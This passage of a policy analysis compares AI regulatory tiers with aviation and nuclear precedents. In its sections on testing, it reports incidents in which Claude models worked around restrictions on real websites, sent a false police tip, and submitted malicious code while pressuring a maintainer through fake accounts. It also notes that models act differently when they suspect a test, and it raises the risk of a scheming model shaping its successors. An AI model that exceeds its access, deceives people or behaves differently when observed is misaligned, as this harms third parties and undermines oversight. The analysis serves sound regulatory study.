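| Halves every 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Halves every 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Falls threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as estimated, a developer could have matched a 2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in October 2026, which is below even the EU's upper-tier threshold. At the slowest rate in the estimated range, the developer would still have needed only about a sixth of the original compute.

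These numbers are rough because Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023 and measured how well those models predicted text. The training compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or slower than the estimated rate, and extra inference compute can reduce it further.

A compute threshold that stays the same for even three years lets considerably more capable models into the lower tier. Thresholds based on seats or watts do not have this problem, so the NRC could leave its 1958 test-reactor threshold unchanged without letting more dangerous reactors into the lighter class.

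### More models above the line

Lowering the threshold would keep it tied to the same level of ability, but more models are already crossing the existing one as budgets grow. Epoch AI has identified 33 published models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It puts only two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The list stops in mid-2025, before Grok 4, so the totals for late 2026 are certainly higher.

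Even that count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it believes another 22 models are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out that they exceed it. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its compute from its test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

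Published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ far more. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. The outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used is about 60 times as high. Regulators can require developers to report the real figure, but outsiders often have little information for checking whether a company has complied.

Forecasts consistently show the number of models above each threshold growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that there were 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had then found. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. The 95th-percentile forecasts are 306 and 148.

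Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as record-setting or highly cited ones, and doesn't count later versions of the same base model separately. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment levels off soon and 528 if it booms.

The same threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. By 2030, a regulator could have to oversee more than 200 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, while developers could use a small fraction of that compute to build models with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023.

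### Thresholds that follow the largest model

Setting the threshold relative to the largest model is one way to keep the number of models above it manageable. Erben and colleagues suggest a tenth of the largest known training run, or a figure that follows the general trend in frontier training. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the first option would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate, four are above that and two are right on it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, would leave the upper tier.

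A relative threshold would limit a regulator's workload much better than a fixed one. Epoch AI projects that 11 notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. The EU's definition of an upper-tier model is also relative, since it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The drawback is that a model can leave the tier because a competitor has trained a bigger one, without becoming any safer. Epoch AI's median scenario has the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model as large as today's largest would drop below the line in about 18 months. Better training methods would shorten the wait. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold a year, the line rises by a factor of

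4.6 × 3 ≈ 14

a year, measured by what the compute can achieve. A new model that only matched today's best would then fall below the line in about ten and a half months.

That would be acceptable if society had by then learned to deal with such models. Erben and colleagues think this will sometimes be the case, because people adapt and can use other AI models for defence. But ten months is a short time to build defences against a new kind of cyberattack, and much too short for a new pathogen.

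Aviation regulators do not set thresholds relative to the largest aircraft. When Airbus introduced the A380, the FAA kept smaller airliners in Part 25, because a crash of a 180-seat aeroplane could still kill as many people as before. The American state laws also address absolute harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a relative threshold suits them less well than it suits the EU.

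A relative threshold is also harder for companies to plan around. Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train their newest models, so a company might not know where the threshold is when it begins training. Basing the threshold on the overall trend in compute would make it steadier and more predictable, but less accurate if the trend changed.

### Who can change a threshold, and how fast

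If a threshold needs regular adjustment, it matters who can adjust it and how long that takes.

| Rule or threshold | Who can change it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| FAA limits for light-sport aircraft | The FAA, by rulemaking | Proposed in July 2023, final in July 2025, design provisions in force in July 2026 |
| NRC Part 53 | The NRC, by rulemaking | Ordered by Congress in January 2019, proposed in October 2024, in force in April 2026 |
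| NRC rule on evidence from demonstration reactors | The NRC, by rulemaking | Proposed in April 2026, final in October 2026 |
| EU upper tier, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | Three months for objections, which either body can extend by three more |
| California, 10^26 operations | The legislature | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |

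The FAA and the NRC can change many of their own thresholds without a vote in Congress, but they have to publish a proposal, give the public time to comment and respond to the comments. This normally takes years. The NRC gave the public 60 days to comment on Part 53, then extended the period, and the rule took effect eighteen months after the proposal.

The NRC has moved faster under President Trump's order to revise its regulations. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the October rule the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency completed under the order. The NRC finished it in less than seven months, including a review of 136 comments. But that rule only lets applicants use existing test data, and they still have to meet every safety requirement. Part 57, which would create a new tier, has been slower. The proposal was due by 23 February 2026, but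 the NRC published it on 1 May and then allowed about six weeks for comments. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timeline put the final rule in January 2027, two months after the order's deadline.

The European Commission has the quickest formal route. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. The Act requires the Commission to do this "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (quoted in Harned, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*). After consulting national experts and drafting the text, the Commission could finish the process in well under a year.

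California's legislature kept the power to change which models and developers SB 53 covers. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the evidence every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department has to consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to make any change, and the governor could veto it. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but they would not apply to a dangerous model that falls outside the law.

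One risk of a quicker procedure is that an agency could raise a threshold within a few months because companies complained. Public comments and legislative votes at least force the agency or the legislature to defend the change in public.

### The pressure to raise the EU's threshold

The Commission has had the power to change its threshold since the AI Act took effect in August 2024, and people have pressed it to do so for much of that time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The French developer Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about the risks of advanced AI,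 also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because they think the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They weigh which models and risks the regulator wants to cover, how many models it has the staff to assess, and what the rules cost developers. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold over time, while society's growing ability to cope and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it.

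They want the regulator and outside experts to review the figure twice a year, looking at the number of models above it, recent gains in ability and new evidence on training efficiency. Training efficiency is expensive to measure because it requires repeating training runs with and without particular improvements. Erben and colleagues ask whether the regulator could fund these experiments itself.

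The proposed threshold is meant to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would need frequent review. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed only two models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its median projection was 10 such models by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would capture the intended number for about a year.

A higher threshold would also exempt models that are much more capable than the old one did. If training has become three times as efficient each year, a model just under 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to one trained with

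10^26 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP

in late 2023, when EU negotiators settled on 10^25. In those terms, the threshold would have risen 270-fold in three years. This is a smaller problem in the EU than it would be in California, because the Commission can still place a dangerous model in the upper tier one at a time. It would have to find that model first, without the notification that a developer sends when it crosses the threshold.

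By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although it expected to start enforcing the rules that August. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began, and there has been no sign since of a delegated act to change it.

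## Should experimental AI models get lighter rules, as experimental aircraft and research reactors do?

A compute threshold applies regardless of why a developer trained a model or who will use it. Aviation and nuclear regulators do consider purpose, and have lighter tiers for aircraft and reactors built for testing, training or learning. An AI developer could ask for similar treatment for a model it has not released.

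### How an experimental certificate works

Suppose a company has built a prototype of an electric four-seat aeroplane. It can't yet prove that the aeroplane meets Part 23, because much of the proof has to come from flying it. The company applies to the FAA for an experimental certificate, which the agency issues only for the purposes listed in the eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*. Manufacturers can use one to test new designs and equipment, show compliance with the rules, train crews or demonstrate an aircraft to buyers. Other purposes include air racing, flying in air shows and operating amateur-built aircraft.

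The application needs very little information about the design. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* requires the company to state the purpose of the experiment, estimate the number of flights or the time needed, name the areas where it will fly, and supply drawings or photographs. After inspecting the aeroplane, the FAA can ask for any other information it needs to protect the general public. To demonstrate the aeroplane to customers, the company must also have a maintenance programme and have flown it for at least 50 hours.

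The FAA then limits how the company uses the aeroplane. The eCFR lists these general limits, to which the agency can add others:

- The company may fly only for the purpose on the certificate.
- It must stay inside an assigned area until it has shown that the aeroplane is controllable at all normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics.
- It must avoid densely populated areas and congested airways, and fly by day in good visibility, unless the FAA authorises otherwise.
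- The pilot must warn everyone on board, and air traffic control, that the aircraft is experimental.
- Nobody may use it for airline or charter flights, or for a list of other paid operations. Some paid flight training is allowed.

### Test aircraft and amateur-built aircraft

Experimental certificates cover both manufacturers' test aircraft, which are normally being tested for type certification, and amateur-built aircraft, which can stay experimental for as long as they fly.

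| | Manufacturer's test aircraft | Amateur-built aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The company | Amateurs, who must do more than half the work for their own education or recreation |
| How long the certificate lasts | Up to three years, renewable | Usually without limit |
| Flight over crowded areas | Only with FAA authorisation | Mostly possible once testing is over |
| Usual outcome | A type certificate, or the company drops the design | None; the aircraft remains experimental |

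*The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the FAA regulates aircraft built by amateurs. The FAA reviews the paperwork and inspects the aircraft once, when it is finished. Unlike some foreign regulators, it does not approve the project in advance or inspect the work in progress. The builder then test-flies the aircraft, usually for 25 or 40 hours, over a sparsely populated area and without passengers. After certifying in the logbook that the tests are complete, the builder can carry passengers, but not for money.

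The limit on flying over crowded areas also loosens at that point. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents people who build their own aircraft, says in *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* that owners may usually cross such areas to take off or land. They may also cross them at other times if they stay high enough to land without endangering anyone if the engine fails.

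In both cases the FAA checks the design less and restricts exposure more. It can accept weaker evidence that the aircraft is safe because fewer people will be in or under it, and those on board know the risks.

The NRC makes a similar trade-off with research reactors. They get the lighter rules that Congress asked for, but must meet a much stricter accident dose limit than power plants. That limit restricts how much radiation a reactor can release in an accident, while the FAA mainly restricts where experimental aircraft can fly.

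Even under lighter rules, nobody may build a test reactor or fly an experimental aircraft without permission, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They examine both as precedents for AI and find that the NRC regulates test reactors in largely the same way as commercial ones. The owner needs a construction permit and an operating licence, and must submit safety analyses and a security plan, accept inspections and report incidents. Stix and colleagues overstate the similarity by including the General Design Criteria, which don't apply to test reactors.

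### The record of amateur-built aircraft

Amateur-built aircraft have a clearly worse safety record than factory-built ones. The NTSB found that in 2010 they had 5.27 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, against 1.56 for a comparison group of other single-engine piston aeroplanes, piston helicopters, balloons and gliders. Over the decade from 2001, their fatal accident rate was about four times that of the comparison group. The ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, found in *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2* that from 1988 to 2010 their rate of fatal and serious-injury accidents was more than five times that of similar factory-built aircraft.

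Those figures are old, and the number of deaths has since fallen. EAA (2026) counts 29 fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft in the year to September 2025 and says the total has dropped by more than 25% in a decade. A count can't be compared with other aircraft without knowing the hours flown. A rough estimate is possible from two older figures. Amateur-built aircraft flew 4% of general aviation hours in 2010, according to the NTSB, and all general aviation flew 28.4 million hours in 2023, according to FLYING's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in General Aviation Accidents for 2023*. If the share is unchanged, the rate is

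29 ÷ (0.04 × 28.4 million) ≈ 2.6 per 100,000 hours

The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 0.68 for all general aviation in fiscal 2024. That group includes professionally flown business jets, so part of the fourfold difference is unrelated to who built the aircraft.

It is tempting to blame the gap on unchecked designs, but they probably explain only some of it. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) analysed fatal accidents from 1989 to 2023 and found that equipment failure caused about twice as large a share of them in amateur-built aeroplanes as in factory-built ones. Airframe failures were the most common type, and more than half of those came from errors in building the aircraft. But equipment failure starts only about 8% of general aviation accidents. Suppose the share is 8% for factory-built aircraft and 16% for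 amateur-built ones, and apply those shares to the 2010 rates:

factory-built: 1.56 × 0.08 ≈ 0.12 per 100,000 hours

amateur-built: 5.27 × 0.16 ≈ 0.84 per 100,000 hours

The difference of 0.72 is about a fifth of the total gap of 3.71. The true share may be larger, because the study found its cases by searching accident records for words such as "fatigue" and "corrosion", and that method could miss an engine that stopped because of a badly built fuel system. The NTSB thought requiring builders to document a fuel-system test could prevent many engine failures.

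Much of the remaining risk comes from pilots' unfamiliarity with the aircraft. Pilots in amateur-built accidents had at least as much total experience as other private pilots but much less in the type they were flying. Of the 224 accidents in 2011, 32 involved aircraft in the test phase, and 14 happened on a new owner's first flight in a second-hand aircraft. Builders don't have to give the FAA their test results or write a flight manual, so a buyer may know little about how the aircraft behaves near its limits.

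The safety record of experimental aircraft is evidence that a lighter regulatory tier leads to more deaths, mostly among people who chose the risk. The restrictions on exposure protect people on the ground much more than those on board. They also work less well once the aircraft is sold, because the buyer didn't build it and may not understand it.

### Two reactor accidents

The worst accident at a small American reactor happened outside the civilian licensing system. SL-1 was an Army prototype at a government test site in Idaho, designed to heat and power remote radar stations. It produced only 3 megawatts of heat, so by power alone it would count as a research reactor today. On 3 January 1961, while three servicemen were reassembling the control rod equipment, one of them raised the central rod by about 20 inches, when the job required about 4. For a few thousandths of a second, the reactor's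 power jumped to nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times its normal level, and the resulting explosion killed all three.

The remote site protected people outside it from serious harm, but it couldn't protect the crew. Their safety depended on the reactor's design, in which withdrawing a single rod was enough to start a runaway reaction. SL-1 also shows a weakness in using power to trigger stricter rules, because a reactor's licensed power doesn't limit how violently it can surge if somebody makes a mistake. Reactor designers have since had to ensure that a reactor stays shut down even with its most effective rod fully withdrawn.

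The accident at NIST's 20-megawatt test reactor in Maryland was much milder. In February 2021, while operators were restarting it after refuelling, an improperly latched fuel element moved out of place, lost cooling and partly melted. The reactor shut down automatically when instruments detected radiation in the exhaust air. The estimated dose at the site boundary was below 0.0005 rem, less than a fifty-thousandth of the NRC's 25-rem limit for siting a test reactor.

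The accident at NIST's research reactor supports the NRC's view that an accident at a small reactor has small consequences, even when fuel melts. It is weaker support for light inspection, because NIST had let training and procedures deteriorate, and the NRC's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the agency's inspections had failed to identify problems there. The reactor stayed shut for two years, a considerable loss to the scientists who relied on it.

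### Leaving the experimental stage

A manufacturer uses experimental flights to collect the evidence it needs for a type certificate. It first tests the design for itself and fixes any problems it finds. It then flies a second set of tests to show that the design complies with each rule, and FAA pilots fly some of these too. An aircraft with a new type of turbine engine generally needs at least 300 more flight hours to show that it works reliably. Once the FAA has issued the type certificate and approved the factory, each new aircraft is entitled to a standard airworthiness certificate without further evidence, although the FAA may still inspect it.

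Flight tests could never prove the safety targets by themselves. If an aircraft flies n hours without a certain failure, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 3 ÷ n per hour, with 95% confidence. For 300 hours that gives

3 ÷ 300 = 1 in 100 per hour

The target for an airliner is that each type of catastrophic failure should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers combine tests with an analysis of how each part can fail.

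To show the NRC that the safety features of a novel reactor design work, a company previously had to either combine analysis, test programmes and operating experience or test a prototype. The agency finalised a rule adding a third option on 22 October 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). The applicant can cite an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, if the reactor has been tested and has worked safely.

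The NRC does not treat the earlier authorisation as a licence. The applicant must identify which NRC requirements the old evidence satisfies and address anything that has changed, including the design, the hazards, the site and the assumptions behind the safety analysis. Suppose the Department of Energy authorised a demonstration reactor in the Idaho desert partly because nobody lived nearby. A company that wants to build the same reactor beside a factory could reuse the data on fuel behaviour, but would need a new argument that people nearby would be safe.

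President Trump's order goes further in one respect, since it would limit the NRC's review to risks from the new use and leave out those the other department has already addressed. That avoids duplicated work if the first review was thorough, but SL-1 was also a government reactor, and it ran for more than two years before the accident revealed how dangerous its central rod was.

AI developers have no good counterpart to the analysis of failing parts, so they depend much more on tests. Suppose a company's staff use a new model in a million sessions without a serious failure. By the same statistical rule, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate that low could still mean 300 failures a day after release. The staff were also mostly trying to get work done, so the million sessions provide almost no evidence about how the model would respond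 to users who want to build a weapon. An AI version of the NRC rule would let the developer reuse its internal evidence but require it to explain what changes when the public gets access.

### Research and internal use in AI law

The EU's AI Act exempts much research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, though not testing in real-world conditions.

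It is less clear whether the Act applies when a developer uses an unreleased model inside the company. Stix and colleagues argue that it could, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. On their reading, a developer that used an AI system internally to help build its successor would have left the research stage. Recital 25 excludes systems used only for research, but they dismiss that passage, arguing that recitals are not binding.

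Their reading is possible, but weaker than they suggest. Article 2(6) puts the same research exclusion into the binding text. The definition they rely on also covers AI systems, while the duties triggered by training compute apply to models. Another recital, number 97, supports both sides. Under it, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that don't affect outsiders, but models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A court may have to settle the question.

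American state laws are clearer. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use, although a large frontier developer's framework and risk summaries must still cover internal use. Stix and colleagues also list laws and bills in other states that define a deployer as anyone who "uses" a system. Most of these cover automated decisions that affect people's lives, so they would rarely apply to a laboratory's own coding assistant.

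All these laws relax the checks on unreleased models, but none sets a general limit on where such a model can act, so a developer can connect one to the internet. A company with an experimental aeroplane also gets lighter checks, but it must keep the aeroplane away from cities.

### The case for light rules on research

The best argument for a lighter tier is that developers need to run a model to gather evidence about its safety. An AI regulator could not ask for full proof of safety before a developer had run the model, just as the FAA could not ask for flight-test results before allowing test flights. Some of the most useful tests are uncomfortable ones. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, researchers may need to remove its safeguards and ask it to try. Rules that treated such tests like a public release would discourage them, even though they are the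 tests a regulator most needs.

Requiring full applications would also burden university groups and small companies, which run many experiments on models far less capable than those already on the market. Each application would take more effort than the experiment and give the regulator very little information.

Chemical regulation is more graded, imposing more duties as more people could be exposed. According to Stix and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets a company make small quantities of a new substance solely for research without notifying the agency. The company must assess the health risks from the information it has and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance. Before trying the product on a test market, it must persuade the EPA that there is no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum amount it will make and how many people could be exposed.

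Research does not always get lighter rules. Anyone who wants to possess certain dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, for any purpose must register with the government and show that safety and security measures are in place. Research on Ebola virus is valuable, but an escape could be as harmful as a deliberate release.

### When a test reaches the real world

Stix and colleagues put aircraft and reactors in an appendix because accidents with them are usually more local than those with pathogens or chemicals. The main objection to an experimental tier for AI is that its accidents may not be local. Aviation can relax its checks because a test aeroplane over a desert can't quickly reach a city, whereas a model with internet access can reach a website anywhere within seconds of the start of a test.

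On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

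In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a report in Fortune, and other coverage say the tip was marked as spam and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The risk came from what the test allowed the model to access. A tier for new or very large models would not necessarily have covered Haiku 4.5, which was one of Anthropic's smaller models and had been on sale since 2025.

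When an AI test sends a stray message, the delay in noticing it matters as much as the message itself. The message can go unnoticed for weeks while the same test runs repeatedly. When a test aeroplane crashes, by contrast, the company knows at once, and investigators can ground similar aircraft the same day.

A more serious case came from a government laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute, which describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In a July test of cyberattack skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had run the test with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on, relaxing both the checks and the limits on exposure, whereas an experimental aircraft certificate normally relaxes the checks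 but keeps the limits on exposure.

When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, so warnings in the instructions are a poor substitute for network barriers.

None of these incidents did much damage, and the organisations involved investigated them and published the results. They are weak evidence that current AI tests are dangerous, but much stronger evidence that developers can't assume a test will stay contained. More capable models would make the same mistake more harmful.

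An AI permit modelled on the experimental certificate could require much the same information as the FAA does. The developer would state the test's purpose and duration and, in place of a flight area, list the networks, accounts and tools the model could reach. Early tests would run on an isolated copy of the internet, and the developer would open real connections only after showing that the model stayed within its limits. The developer would also label test traffic so that websites could recognize it, as pilots of experimental aircraft tell air traffic control that their aircraft are experimental.

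The weakness of testing a model in a simulated internet is that the model may act differently if it can tell that the internet is simulated. Remote test flights avoid this problem because an aeroplane handles the same way over a desert as over a city. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. Some tests will therefore probably need real connections, which could go through a filter that lets the model read live pages but holds back anything it tries to send until a person approves it.

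### When internal use stops being an experiment

Exposure limits work for a test with a start and an end, but they are harder to apply to a model that a company uses every day for ordinary production, even if the model has never been on sale. Stix and colleagues quote a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write 90% of code. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions, according to a securities filing the company made in October.

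Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could influence the research that produces its successors, and its developer might not notice. A company, or a small group within it, could also gain so much from models unknown to outsiders that it acquired dangerous political power. Both are predictions about more advanced systems, but neither outcome depends on a release, so a rule that begins at release would come too late.

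Under the proposal, a technical team would test each new model and put safeguards in place before staff could use it. A separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether to allow internal use, by whom and for what. The company would share the test results and its rules for internal use with selected government agencies and plan with them for emergencies. These duties would start only when a model crossed an agreed level of danger, so most research would be unaffected.

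They address these recommendations to companies and leave legislation for later. That makes the scheme lighter than almost all the precedents they studied, in which a government agency gives approval. The FAA issues the experimental certificate, the NRC licenses the test reactor and the EPA approves the test market. The exception is small-scale chemical research, where the company assesses its own risks but loses the permission if it uses any of the substance commercially for something other than research.

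A similar boundary would suit AI. A developer could test a new model under light rules for a fixed period, with restricted connections. The developer would need fuller approval once the model was doing the company's regular work or helping to train its successor with little human review. The FAA's three-year limit on test certificates would be too long, since developers now replace their models within months. A certificate with no time limit, like the one for amateur-built aircraft, would be worse, because a company could keep its most capable model in the experimental tier for as long as it chose not to sell it.

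## Could AI tiers rest on tested capability or on the company instead of compute?

A regulator can use compute to choose which models to examine, but not to determine how dangerous each one is. It could instead test what each model can do, or set duties by the size of the developer. The leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and the American state laws use revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties.

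### Capability thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four capability thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** A model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.
- **New weapons.** A model can replace the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon, one that could do as much harm as Covid-19.
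- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on a model and give it wide access, and it could plausibly use that access to make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI can do the work of large, expert research teams or speed it up dramatically.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, it plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, limits on which customers can bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. It recommends that all developers show convincingly that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model.

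The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to spot models approaching a level, and reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one.

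These policies are voluntary, and companies can loosen them. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments. The state laws don't prevent this, because a large developer can replace its published framework with a weaker one if it gives a justification.

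### One threshold, from measurement to safeguard

Anthropic's automated-research threshold has had the most public test. The company treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

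The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give

9^2 = 81

so progress has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold gain.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of 9^1.97, or about 76. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned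 towards thinking the models had not.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from the project's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project. On an internal index of test results, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly a tenfold speed-up of the researchers' own work, because progress also depends on computing power. A threshold of "twice as fast" can therefore mean very different things depending on whether the developer measures overall progress or the speed of its researchers' work.

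On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told American securities regulators that the company itself had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misbehaviour by staff or by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' goals and behaviour, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters. It will publish its progress, subject to outside review. The policy doesn't require it to stop or slow training. Under the much tougher industry recommendations, a developer should be able to argue that neither a state-backed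 team nor its own chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

A regulator that adopted this threshold would have trouble enforcing it. The measured figure was within 2% of the threshold, and part of the test is a judgement about what caused the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Forecasts let a company act before the danger arrives, but outsiders can check them only if they can see them.

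### How the EU can designate a smaller model

The EU's AI Act allows for capability differently. The European Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier by applying the criteria in Annex XIII. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, lists these criteria. They include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, test results, and the model's reach in the European market, one marker of which is 10,000 registered business users.

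Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model matches the best systems on tests of cyberattack skill and has 12,000 business customers in the EU. The company doesn't have to notify anyone that the model may belong in the upper tier. The Commission can act on its own or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It then weighs the criteria and decides whether the model belongs in that tier.

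The Annex gives no weights and no score that automatically triggers designation, so a developer can't work out in advance how the Commission will combine a strong test result with a modest customer base. This uncertainty is reasonable because it lets the Commission catch unusual models, as long as designations stay rare and the Commission explains them. Secret criteria would be much worse. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it had not specified, although no statute requires a licence.

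### Is there an AI version of the accident dose?

Capability thresholds resemble the consequence tests used in nuclear power and aviation, such as the 1-rem dose test in the NRC's proposed Part 57 or the FAA's limits on the probability of catastrophic failure. In both the NRC and FAA tests, the applicant calculates a result by a method the regulator accepts and compares it with a published number.

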